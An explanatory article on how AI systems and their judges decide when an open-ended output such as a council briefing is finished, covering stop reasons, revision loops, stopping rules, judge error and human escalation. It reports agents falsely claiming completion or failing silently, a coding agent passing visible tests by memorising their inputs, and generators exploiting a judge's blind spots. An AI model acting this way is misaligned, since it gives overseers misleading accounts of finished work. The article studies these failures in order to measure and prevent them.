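# How AI systems and their evaluators judge when an open-ended output is finished

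## What it means for an open-ended output to be finished

An open-ended output is a result, such as a text, a design or a plan, for a task that many different versions could satisfy. AI systems built on large language models produce many such outputs, such as reports, emails, lesson plans and illustrations. When such a system writes computer code, there is often a completion signal, an outside fact that shows the task is done. This is usually a test that the program passes. An essay or a plan has no such test, so the system needs a substitute. It can judge its own work, follow a rule that stops the work at some threshold or budget, or leave the decision to a person.

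Suppose a council officer asks an AI system for a two-page briefing that lets a town councillor decide how to vote on the future of the town's swimming pool. The draft is exactly two pages long and has headings, and its dozen sources all exist and support the text. It covers the pool's history, attendance over fifteen years and what other towns did with their pools. But it doesn't set out the council's choice between paying for a new roof and closing the pool in March, or give the cost of either option. A program that counted pages, headings and sources would pass this draft, but the councillor still couldn't use it to decide how to vote.

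### Four questions about one briefing

"Is it finished?" sounds like one question. For the briefing it is at least four:

- Has the text stopped changing from one draft to the next?
- Is it well made, meaning clear, accurate and in a sensible order?
- Does it satisfy the words of the request?
- Does it do what the person meant?

The same output can easily get different answers to these questions. A model asked for another revision may return almost the same text, because its instructions don't mention the missing choice. The prose may be excellent. Whether the output meets the wording of the request is less clear. "Two pages" is easy to verify, but the request also says "lets a councillor decide", and a lenient grader could accept any informative text about the pool as meeting it. The last question is whether the output says or achieves what the person who asked wanted, which the wording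 may not fully state. A scrappy half-page note with two options and two prices would fail on length and style, but it might be just what the officer wanted.

Each signal that a system can actually use answers only some of these questions.

| Signal | What it bears on | What can still be wrong with the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive drafts are nearly identical | Whether the text has stopped changing | Anything at all, since a bad draft can be stable |
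| A grading model gives the prose a high score | Whether the text is well made, as far as the grader can tell | The choice is missing |
| Automatic checks of length, headings and sources | The countable part of the request | The choice is missing |
| A yes or no on each item of a list of criteria | The wording of the request, and some of the craft | Whatever nobody thought to put on the list |
| The officer accepts the draft | The intended meaning, mostly | A wrong figure that the officer didn't notice |

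### The parts of the machinery

The generator is the model that produces the briefing, and the judge is the model that assesses it. The judge may be a separate model or the same model with a different prompt. Judges tend to rate their own model's outputs higher than the quality warrants, a bias called self-preference. A judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names both options" and "gives a cost for each". In a revision loop, the generator redrafts in response to the judge's criticism and the judge grades the new draft. The stopping rule is the condition that ends a loop or an agent's work, such as a score of eight out of ten or five rounds, whichever comes first.

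Some systems also attach a confidence to an output or a verdict, which is an estimate of how likely it is to be right. This number is of little use unless it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers. Of a hundred briefings with a confidence of 90%, about ninety should turn out to be right. Someone must first decide what "right" means for a briefing, which raises the same four questions again. A system can release the outputs above a confidence cut-off and escalate the rest, which means passing outputs it could not verify to a stronger model or a human reviewer, though human reviewers also disagree with one another. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. A higher cut-off lowers coverage and gives the reviewers more to read.

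### A stop shows only that the model stopped

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text ends when the model produces a token that marks the end. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for programmers who use its Claude models, lists seven reasons a response can stop, including a length limit, a full context window, a refusal and a call to an outside tool. The most common, "end_turn", means that Claude ended the response by itself. It can accompany an empty response of only two or three tokens. According to Anthropic, one cause is that a programmer adds text after every tool result, and Claude picks up the pattern and ends its turn there. So the ending depends at least partly on the shape of the conversation, which is unrelated to whether the requested text has been written.

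The same holds for agents, systems in which a model repeatedly calls tools such as a web search until it has a result. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a "final output" as text of the desired type with no tool calls. Anthropic describes the loop in its own agent software as running until the task is complete, but the software also checks for a response without tool calls. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent repairs some authentication code, reruns the tests, gets three passes and then reports that the bug is gone. The tests make that report believable, whereas the final message of the pool briefing could sound just as positive without any check to support it.

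Both companies let programmers cap the number of turns, and Anthropic also lets them cap spending. Anthropic recommends setting a budget because an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase" can otherwise run for a long time. Caps are a sensible precaution, but reaching one does not necessarily mean the task is finished.

### Ways to get the ending wrong

A system can stop too early, keep working after the output is good enough, return a worse version than an earlier one, or falsely report success.

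Premature stops are easy to define when a system logs each piece of its work. *DIG to Heal* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, defines early termination as submitting while there is still reachable work that no agent has taken up. It defines missing termination as failing to submit within a reasonable time after the system has dealt with all the work. The briefing has no such log, so the absent cost figures count as remaining work only for a reader who knows that the briefing needs them.

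An early stop can also have several causes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of failures from 150 recorded runs, and their dataset now holds more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. Their taxonomy lists premature termination, ignorance of the termination conditions, absent verification and incorrect verification as separate failures. The distinction matters for repairs because a better judge won't help an agent that never received a stopping rule.

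*Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026) describes a case of work that ran on too long. Li, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked a Claude agent to raise a web page's score to 100 on Lighthouse, an automated page-quality test. An artificial delay on the page made any score much above 89 impossible. The first $1.40 raised the score from 26 to 89, and the other $2.84, or 67% of the bill, didn't improve it. Around the fifth attempt the agent correctly declared the goal impossible, but a separate judge sent it back 14 times. This is one run from an investor's essay, on a task designed to be unreachable, though it does show that a separate judge can be the part that fails.

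Extra rounds of revision can also make an output worse, so a loop that always returns its latest draft may return one that is worse than the draft before it. In *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories, poems and essays with a model. Some complained that its changes were too aggressive, and one reported that it had removed an idea entirely after being asked to adjust it. Keeping earlier drafts helps only if the system can tell which draft was better.

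False completion is a claim that a task is done when it is not. A silent failure is similar but need not include an explicit claim of success. The system returns a plausible-looking but unusable response with no error signal. In the multi-agent tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), 75.17% of failures were silent. An officer who receives a finished-looking briefing with no warning will probably treat it as finished.

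### From the checkable to pure judgement

Tasks range from those an outside check can settle completely to those that rest only on somebody's judgement. Li adds a second dimension, how easily a system can edit one part of the work without redoing the rest, and argues that a task's position depends on how the work is represented. An open-ended picture is hard to repair or verify, but both become easier when the picture is represented as editable lines and shapes and paired with a reference image.

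Even when an output can be tested, passing the tests doesn't prove that it is finished, because the tests only stand in for the task. Li cites an agent in a coding benchmark that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" which passed the visible tests by memorising their inputs, though it wasn't what anyone wanted.

With tests, evaluators can measure whether a given step helped. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used software test suites to check whether asking a simulated user clarifying questions improved performance. Asking more questions often made no difference or made performance worse. A model trained to favour relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Nobody can run the same experiment on the pool briefing, because it has no test suite.

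Most real tasks, including the briefing, combine requirements that can be checked with others that need judgement. A script can count the pages, and a person with the council's accounts can verify the price of the roof. Whether the draft treats closure fairly is a matter of judgement, and councillors on opposite sides of the vote might never agree about it. A rubric makes more of the task checkable. Once someone has thought to include "gives a cost for each option", for example, an evaluator can mark it yes or no.

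### Why intended meaning is hard to measure

The officer's request doesn't mention the roof, the March deadline or the councillor's worry about the budget. It is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information a good result depends on. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in a list of 36 kinds of failure drawn from 55 studies of AI agents. Its entry for "ambiguous goal" describes plans that are internally coherent but diverge from what the user intended. In its example, a music pupil tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow", which might refer to the playback, the pace of learning or the timing of a segment.

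Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured what such gaps do to deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. They began with two weeks of logs from three junior researchers and picked out conversations in which the person reworded a query after reading the answer. In 176 of 203 cases the final query contained information that the initial one lacked. Of those 176, 45% had lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% precise terminology and 33% preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of information from complete benchmark queries, ran three agents on both versions and graded every answer against the complete query. The effect of an omission is

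$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[S(a(q_r);\,q) - S(a(q);\,q)\big]$$

where $q$ is the complete query, $q_r$ the version with something missing, $a(\cdot)$ the agent's answer and $S(\cdot\,;q)$ its score against the needs in $q$.

Removing even a single detail reduced coverage of those needs for a large share of the queries. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change by a statistically significant amount. The agents wrote well-sourced answers to a somewhat different question, much like the pool briefing. Most often they gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking.

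These results call for caution because a model did the grading and the three agents did not include the closed commercial products, which may ask more often. One result also fits poorly with the briefing example, since Wen and colleagues count a request for a comparison as a preference, and removing preferences generally did little harm. But only 150 altered queries tested preferences, compared with 477 for scope.

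All of this requires a complete query to grade against. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use one in their method for image generation, described in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split a very detailed description of a picture into separate details, weight each one by importance, hide some and let an assistant ask questions. A judge then decides which hidden details appear in the assistant's final description. The score is the total weight of the recovered details divided by the total weight of all the hidden ones. For example, if three hidden details weigh 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and the assistant recovers the first and last, it scores 1.4 out of 2.0, or 0.7.

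The researchers used simulated users to train a small model on this score. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the training helped users match a reference image more closely with fewer questions. The design works because the experimenters fixed the intent in advance. It wouldn't work for the pool briefing, because nobody has a full specification of it to hide parts of.

The officer may not hold one either. Kim and colleagues argue that people often form their intent by looking at drafts. In their model, $I_t$ is the set of requirements that the user has recognised by turn $t$, and it only grows:

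$$I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$$

The set of wishes a user has discovered, $I_t$, grows when a response asks about, or happens to show, something the user was already disposed to want. Users can put into words only what is in $I_t$, so "what kind of tone would you like?" may get no useful reply from someone who would recognise the right tone on sight. In simulations, a model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions uncovered slightly less of the users' intent on all three tasks than the base model it was built on. This is partly a result of the simulation's design, which prevented users from articulating wishes they had not yet discovered. In a trial with 75 real people in three groups, 84% of those using the new model rated the interaction eight or higher out of ten, against 80% of those using the unmodified model. If the groups were equal in size,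 that is a difference of one person.

Other evidence from users is limited but points the same way. A participant in *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email drafting, said that revising alone meant first working out "what my intent really is", and several others found it quicker to pick from alternatives. *DimSteer* (2026) traces the idea to Slovic's argument that people often form preferences in context, from the options in front of them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices about when they would want drafting help. They ranked urgency as their main reason, but it did not predict their choices. The study concerns the timing of help rather than the content of a text, so it bears only indirectly on the briefing. Still, it is a reason not to take people's accounts of what they want at face value.

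*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that AI systems show a rough draft, perhaps an outline or a sample paragraph, before committing resources to the full task. For the pool briefing, half a page might be enough. If asked about structure beforehand, the officer might well have said "the usual format". On seeing "History of the pool" at the top of the draft, the officer realises that the councillor, who has lived in the town for forty years, needs the two options side by side instead.

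## The theory of when to stop and when to ask a person

Every round in a revision loop uses resources, usually money and time, and may not improve the draft. Stopping is therefore a decision problem, in which another round is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses.

Suppose three more rounds on the pool briefing have expected gains of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and each round has a cost equivalent to 0.02 on that scale. After subtracting the cost, the first round gains 0.08 and the second gains 0.02, but the third loses 0.01, so the system should stop after the second. To put the cost on the quality scale, somebody has to say how much money quality is worth. If the council would pay $2 for a perfect briefing and nothing for a worthless one, four cents is equivalent to 0.02.

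This calculation considers only the next round, which is enough here because the gains shrink, so once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round is either. It can fail when a later round gains more than an earlier one. If the first round gains 0.01 and the second 0.10, a system that looks only one round ahead stops at once and misses a total gain of 0.11 for a total cost of 0.04. This can happen in real revisions when one round finds the quote for the new roof without improving the text, and the next rewrites the briefing around it. Looking only one round ahead is safe only if a round that isn't worth its cost can't lead to one that is.

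### The best rule when the score is reliable

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat revision as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a random process and chooses when to end it. The state of their process is $x$, the best score so far. The loop keeps its best output and discards any new one that scores lower. Stopping pays $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the value of a perfect score. Each further round costs $c$, and the loop can run for at most $N$ rounds. The value of being at score $x$ after round $k$ is then

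$$V_k(x) = \max\big\{\beta x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\big\}$$

where $x'$ is the best score after the next round. The first term is the payoff from stopping now. The second is the payoff from paying for one more round and then choosing well from there on. Since the loop must stop at round $N$, one can work backwards from that round to find the best choice at every earlier one.

In general the best rule could differ from round to round. Hammar and colleagues show that two assumptions reduce it to a single number. A higher score now must never lead to a lower score after the next round, and the gain from a round must shrink, or at least not grow, as the score rises. The best rule is then to stop as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold, which is the lowest $x$ at which

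$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[x' - x] \le c$$

This is the one-step comparison again. It is sufficient because the loop always keeps its best output. Once the best score has passed the threshold, it can't fall back below it, so if another round isn't worth running now, it won't be worth running later.

To estimate the gains, the researchers ran ten rounds of revision on 50 programming tasks with three small commercial models. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly linearly. They then tried the threshold rule on 50 other tasks from the same benchmark. It had the highest value net of cost for all three models and all four settings of $\beta$, ahead of an adaptive rule and fixed limits of one to six rounds. This test somewhat favours the threshold rule, because the researchers had tuned the threshold to maximise the same quantity they used to compare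 the rules. The proof also treats diminishing returns as exact, but the evidence for them is an average curve fitted to the first 50 tasks.

The score doesn't carry over to the briefing. A program that failed its tests scored zero, and one that passed got a score based on its running time and memory use. These are facts about the program, whereas the only score available for the briefing might be a judge's opinion.

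### When the score is only an opinion

Keeping the highest-scoring draft so far is sensible when the scores are accurate. With a noisy judge, the highest score often belongs to a draft that the judge overrated. Even if ten drafts were equally good, the best score so far would still rise, and the loop could cross its threshold by luck. The proof also relies mainly on the retained draft never getting worse, but with a noisy judge its true quality can fall while its score rises.

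Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model a loop in which both the judge and the reviser make mistakes. Let $b$ be the probability that the current draft is good, $r$ the probability that a revision repairs a bad draft, and $d$ the probability that it damages a good one. The expected change from one more revision is

$$G = (1-b)\,r - b\,d$$

so revision helps only while $b < r/(r+d)$. If revision repairs 30% of bad drafts and damages 10% of good ones, for example, the system should stop once it is 75% sure that the draft is good. In three of the settings that Wu and colleagues measured, this boundary ranged from 0.289 to 0.954. The same confidence can therefore be a reason to stop with one reviser and to continue with another.

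The experiments used tasks with known answers. In a stress test on 500 school maths problems, with a prompt that didn't suit the task, five forced revisions cut the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 11.6%. About a quarter of the revisions that broke a correct solution still won a majority of the judge's votes. Stopping by the formula gave 72.2% correct after an average of 0.72 revisions, which was not reliably better than making no revisions. In a more favourable setting, however, five rounds of revision raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%.

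The formula also depends on a judge that can tell good drafts from bad. With a judge that accepted good solutions only three percentage points more often than bad ones, the method ended at 22.3% correct, compared with 80.3% for keeping the first answer. A cruder rule, which kept the old draft unless the new one won at least five more of the judge's eight votes, reached 79.3%. A rule like this is probably the safer default for an essay or a briefing, where nobody has measured the judge's accuracy.

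A stopping rule that compares only stopping with another round of revision leaves out a third option, a longer first attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model check its own answer in a second pass. On 500 competition maths problems, this raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%, but a single attempt with twice the token limit reached 76.0% and used fewer tokens in total. On a set of commonsense questions, always checking lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

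### Looping until the judge approves

A common stopping rule is to revise until the judge passes the draft. Suppose that every draft of the pool briefing lacks the choice between the roof and closure, and that the judge wrongly passes such a draft 10% of the time, independently in each round. The chance of at least one wrong pass in $n$ rounds is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is about 41% after 5 rounds and 88% after 20. A judge that is right nine times out of ten will therefore let this briefing through more often than not if the loop runs for seven rounds or more.

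Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the judge overlooks the missing choice because its rubric doesn't mention it, it will probably overlook it again in the next round. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) handles this by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability $U$, so the chance that a candidate passes $t$ checks is the average of $U^t$ across candidates. The table applies this to three judges that each pass 10% of bad briefings on a first look.

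| How the judge's errors are distributed | Wrong pass within 5 rounds | Wrong pass within 20 rounds | Three wrong passes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bad briefing has a 10% chance in each round | 41% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Half have a 20% chance, half have none | 34% | 49% | 0.4% |
| One in ten always passes, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

So correlated errors make it less risky to loop until the first approval, at least for the same average error rate, but they also make repeated approval much weaker evidence. Three passes in a row would almost rule out a bad briefing if the judge's errors were independent, but the second and third passes add no evidence if the judge has a fixed blind spot.

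The table assumes that the judge's error rate stays the same from draft to draft. In a revision loop it may rise, because the generator reads the judge's criticism and rewrites the draft to meet it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) warn in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a generator can search for outputs that exploit a judge's weaknesses, even if the judge is reliable on isolated cases. If the rate of wrong passes climbs from 10% to 30% in steps of five points, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five rounds is 68%, compared with 41% if the rate stays at 10%.

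### Evidence that allows repeated looks

In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) compare waiting for a high score to a form of "p-hacking" in which a researcher checks the results after every few subjects and stops when they look significant. They prove that if every round has at least some fixed chance of producing a misleadingly good result, a loop that runs long enough is certain to release a bad output.

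Their remedy is an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains the idea through an imaginary gambler who bets against the hypothesis at each step. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the expected wealth never grows:

$$E_0 = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E_t \mid \text{past}] \le E_{t-1}$$

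By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For an error limit of 5%, the wealth must reach 20. Because the limit covers all rounds together, a system can check the wealth after every round and stop at any time. An ordinary p-value needs a sample size fixed in advance and loses its guarantee if the results are checked repeatedly along the way.

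*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a simple case, in which a person tests an AI system's claim with a series of checks. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check. Each pass multiplies the evidence by $1/q$, and a single failure ends in rejection. At $q = 0.1$, two passes bring the evidence to 100, well above 20. If the person carries out each check correctly only with probability $c$, the chance of a false pass can be as high as

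$$1 - c(1-q)$$

With $c = 0.6$ this is 0.46, and it takes four passes to reach 20. The extra checks also reject some sound claims. If a sound claim passes each check 95% of the time, about 19% will fail at least one of the four. $q$ must also hold whatever the results of earlier checks, which rules out a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

Cho and Sun's method uses judge scores, which don't come with a known error rate. They collect high-scoring failures from past runs and give each new score a p-value based on how many of these failures scored at least as high. If 5 in 100 did, the p-value is about 0.05. The system converts each p-value into a bet that multiplies the accumulated evidence, and it releases its output when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. With one standard conversion, $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the evidence by about 2.2, so four such scores in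 a row multiply it by 25. A p-value above 0.25 reduces the evidence. In a test on programming tasks, the method released fewer wrong programs prematurely than simpler stopping rules did, and it still released solutions to many of the tasks that the system eventually solved.

The guarantee limits only how often the system releases anything on tasks that it cannot solve. It doesn't limit the release of a bad early draft on a task that the system could have solved with more work, and the pool briefing may well be such a task. The 5% is also not the share of released outputs that are wrong. If the system cannot solve 30% of tasks, and it releases an output on 5% of these and on 60% of the others, about 3.4% of its releases will come from tasks it cannot solve. Any wrong drafts it releases on the other tasks will add to the share that are wrong. The method also assumes that future failures will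 score no higher than the collected ones, which might not hold for a new generator or a new kind of task.

Hegazy and colleagues offer a guarantee closer to what the council officer needs. They treat each draft as a new hypothesis and limit the expected share of accepted drafts that a better but more expensive check would reject. For a loop that returns one output, this is the probability that the output is bad. The guarantee holds however the generator adapts to the judge during a run, but the threshold is stricter because all the rounds share one error allowance. If ten rounds share an allowance of 5% equally, a draft needs an evidence value of at least 200 to be the first one accepted.

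That evidence comes from a comparison with labelled failures at the same round of past runs, and it can't exceed the number of those failures plus one, so a threshold of 200 requires at least 199 failures. Hegazy and colleagues can relax the threshold by using a second set of labelled runs, but those runs need labels too. In their protein design experiments, a slower and more accurate program supplies the labels. A council is unlikely to have 199 failed briefings on file with trusted verdicts.

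A similar test can check whether further rounds are still worthwhile. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) applies it to systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions. The hypothesis is that the next proposal has an expected gain of at least one percentage point, and the system stops when the evidence against this is strong enough. The method then estimates when the useful gains ended and returns the version from just before that point. On one question-answering benchmark, it stopped at round 4 of a possible 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, against 82.00% for the full run, with 91.6% fewer tokens. The method decides separately when to stop and which version to keep, as a revision loop for essays would also need to do. However, it measures each gain on questions with known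 answers.

### When to ask a person

If the system can't verify an output, it can release it anyway or pay for a review. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is right, $M$ the cost of releasing a wrong one and $R$ the cost of a review. Releasing the output without review has an expected cost of $(1-p)M$. If the reviewer catches and corrects every error, reviewing it costs $R$. Review pays when

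$$R < (1-p)M, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{R}{M}$$

Reviewers miss things, however. If they catch only a share $s$ of the errors, the remaining errors still cost $M$ each, so a review saves $s(1-p)M$ on average. It then pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{sM}$$

With an error cost of $50 and a review cost of $4, the threshold is 0.92 for perfect reviewers and about 0.87 for reviewers who catch 60% of errors. Weaker reviewers should therefore see fewer cases, because each review prevents fewer errors. If they catch less than 8% of errors, review never pays for itself at these prices. If the reviewers who catch 60% of errors also turn 2% of sound outputs into wrong ones that cost the same $50, the threshold falls further, to about 0.84. The 60% and 2% are only illustrations and would have to be replaced with measurements of actual reviewers.

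Under the same formula, a small improvement may be worth paying for only if it takes the output past the threshold for release. Suppose the briefing has an 80% chance of being right and reviewers are perfect. Releasing it has an expected cost of $10 and a review costs $4, so the system should pay for the review. A 50-cent revision that raises the chance to 85% is a waste of money, because the briefing would still need the review. If the same revision raised the chance to 95%, the system could release the briefing without a review at an expected cost of $3, including the revision.

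Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use this kind of calculation in content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They trained a second model to predict when the first is right, and they send cases that score below a cut-off to human reviewers. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate, and the cost of an error by projecting how much business the company would lose when customers left over undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, which would put the threshold described above at 0.36. They assume that reviewers catch every escalated error.

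Their cost formula, however, adds the full cost of a missed error and also subtracts the same amount for a caught one. Each error therefore counts twice in the comparison, which moves the threshold to 0.68 if the predictions are calibrated. In practice, they tried cut-offs between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out cases, and the best was consistently near 0.5. Choosing a cut-off this way can compensate for some miscalibration, but it still depends on having the costs right.

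### The numbers that have to come from outside

The probabilities in these formulas have to be estimated from past cases. Giving a briefing a 90% chance of being right requires a record of similar briefings and a verdict on each. Wu and colleagues use up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after revision just to estimate how often revision helps and how often it does damage. Errors in the probability also cost money. If a model reports 95% confidence in a briefing that has an 85% chance of being right, the system releases it at an expected cost of $7.50, when a perfect review would have cost $4. One way to avoid putting a price on errors is to set the cut-off so that the system's verdicts agree with human ones at a chosen rate, but this needs labelled cases too.

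The costs are just as hard to find. Hammar and colleagues let the user set the value of a perfect score. Bachar and colleagues could at least consult a company's records of customers and wages, but the council has no such figure for the damage done when a councillor votes on the swimming pool without knowing the price of the roof. If a review costs $4, an officer who puts that damage at $20 should release a briefing that has an 85% chance of being right, while one who puts it at $400 should have somebody read the briefing even if that chance is 98%.

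## Experiments on stopping when the text stops changing

A council can still compare two drafts even if it can't estimate the harm a bad briefing would do and has no past briefings with trusted verdicts. If the latest revision is almost the same as the one before it, another round will probably change little, so the loop may as well stop. This rule needs no labelled cases, and its simplest form needs no judge either.

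*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early revision loop in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each step. The criticism should identify specific phrases and include a concrete fix, and each rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the criticism contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. In the experiments, it ran for at most four rounds and returned the last draft.

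Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the loop beat a single draft by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest where evaluators chose the version they preferred. GPT-4's preference score in dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy in school maths rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT criticised its own maths, 94% of its comments were "everything looks good", which left nothing to revise. The maths gains rose to five points or more when an outside source could identify the wrong answers.

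Madaan and colleagues also measured quality after each round, averaged over the three models.

| Task | First draft | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

In the code task, 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained came in the first round. The average scores rise throughout, but the score of an individual output may not. When the model invented acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so the researchers had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to select an output.

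### Measuring change in meaning

A limit of four rounds applies whether the third draft was a complete rewrite or a copy of the second. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule that depends on the text instead:

1. After each round, a small model converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
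2. The system calculates the cosine distance between the new list and the previous one.
3. If the distance is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ for $k$ rounds in a row, the loop stops.
4. If that never happens, the loop stops at a fixed limit.

With $e_t$ as the embedding of draft $t$, the distance is

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_{t-1}}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert e_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25, so the distance is 0.04. Shrivastava used $\varepsilon = 0.06$ and $k = 2$, so 0.04 would count as a small change. Requiring a second small distance guards against stopping after a round with little change that happens to precede a larger revision.

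Shrivastava traces the rule on the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", to which the correct answer is no.

| Round | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | none | 0.54 | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 | Continue |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 | Continue after one small distance |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 | Stop after two small distances |

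A fixed limit of six rounds would have run two more. Shrivastava calls these wasted, although the score reached 0.66 during them, the highest in the trace. The differences in score are small and may be noise in the judge's scoring. Between the third and fourth drafts, the answer grew by 52 words, almost half its length, but the embedding barely changed. That is reasonable if the new words repeat the same point, but a rule that treats 52 new words as no change could also miss an important sentence.

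### Sixty questions and six rounds

The main test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote, criticised and judged the drafts. Shrivastava generated six rounds for each question once, then worked out where each stopping rule would have ended, so all the rules were tested on the same drafts. The quality score combined four measures, including whether the answer was faithful to the passages. Running all six rounds gave an average score of 0.670 out of 1.

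| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic approves the draft | 6.0 | no change | 0.000 |
| Two small distances in a row | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| A single draft | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| Critic, distance and judge's score combined | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | 170% more | +0.115 |

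The distance rule saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Shrivastava also ran a non-inferiority test to check whether any loss was within a chosen margin, here 0.02. The distance rule did not pass because the judge's scores were too noisy to rule out a larger loss.

Rules that ignore the text also compared well with the distance rule. Always stopping after three rounds saved more tokens for about the same score. Stopping after a single draft used even fewer tokens, scored no worse than six rounds, and did pass the non-inferiority test. The distance rule could not have stopped there because it needs two distances, which require at least three drafts.

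The combined rule stopped after fewer rounds than the distance rule, but it cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds because it called the judge after every draft. The critic's approval never ended a run early, whereas the critic in *Self-Refine*'s maths task approved nearly everything. Both critics' verdicts varied too little to be of much use as a stopping signal.

Shrivastava treats the 0.115 gained by picking the best draft with hindsight as the main opportunity, because it suggests that most questions had a much better draft somewhere among the six. Part of that gain is probably an illusion, because the same noisy scores were used both to choose the best draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of six scores would still exceed the average by about 1.27 standard deviations.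 Errors with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole 0.115. The very low p-value reported for the gain doesn't rule this out, since the best of six scores can never be lower than the last one. Having a second judge score the selected drafts would show how much of the gain is real.

Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA is also a poor test of the benefits of revision, because its answers are short and a first draft often suffices. But a single draft may not do best on all questions that, like HotpotQA's, require several passages. In the master's thesis *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) had models propose an answer, comment on whether it was correct and then make a final decision. On questions of this kind, the method clearly outperformed the models' standard answers. Candussio converted the questions to multiple choice so that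 answers could be checked against a key, without a model judging the prose.

### Measuring change in characters

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, a different team from the one that modelled repair and damage, counted changed characters instead of comparing embeddings. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. If $V_t$ is the text after $t$ revisions, the size of the next change is

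$$\Delta_t = \frac{D_t}{L_t}$$

$D_t$ is the edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn $V_t$ into $V_{t+1}$, and $L_t$ is the length of the longer version. Turning "close the pool" into "close this pool" takes one replacement and one insertion. The longer phrase has 15 characters, so the change is 2/15, or about 0.13.

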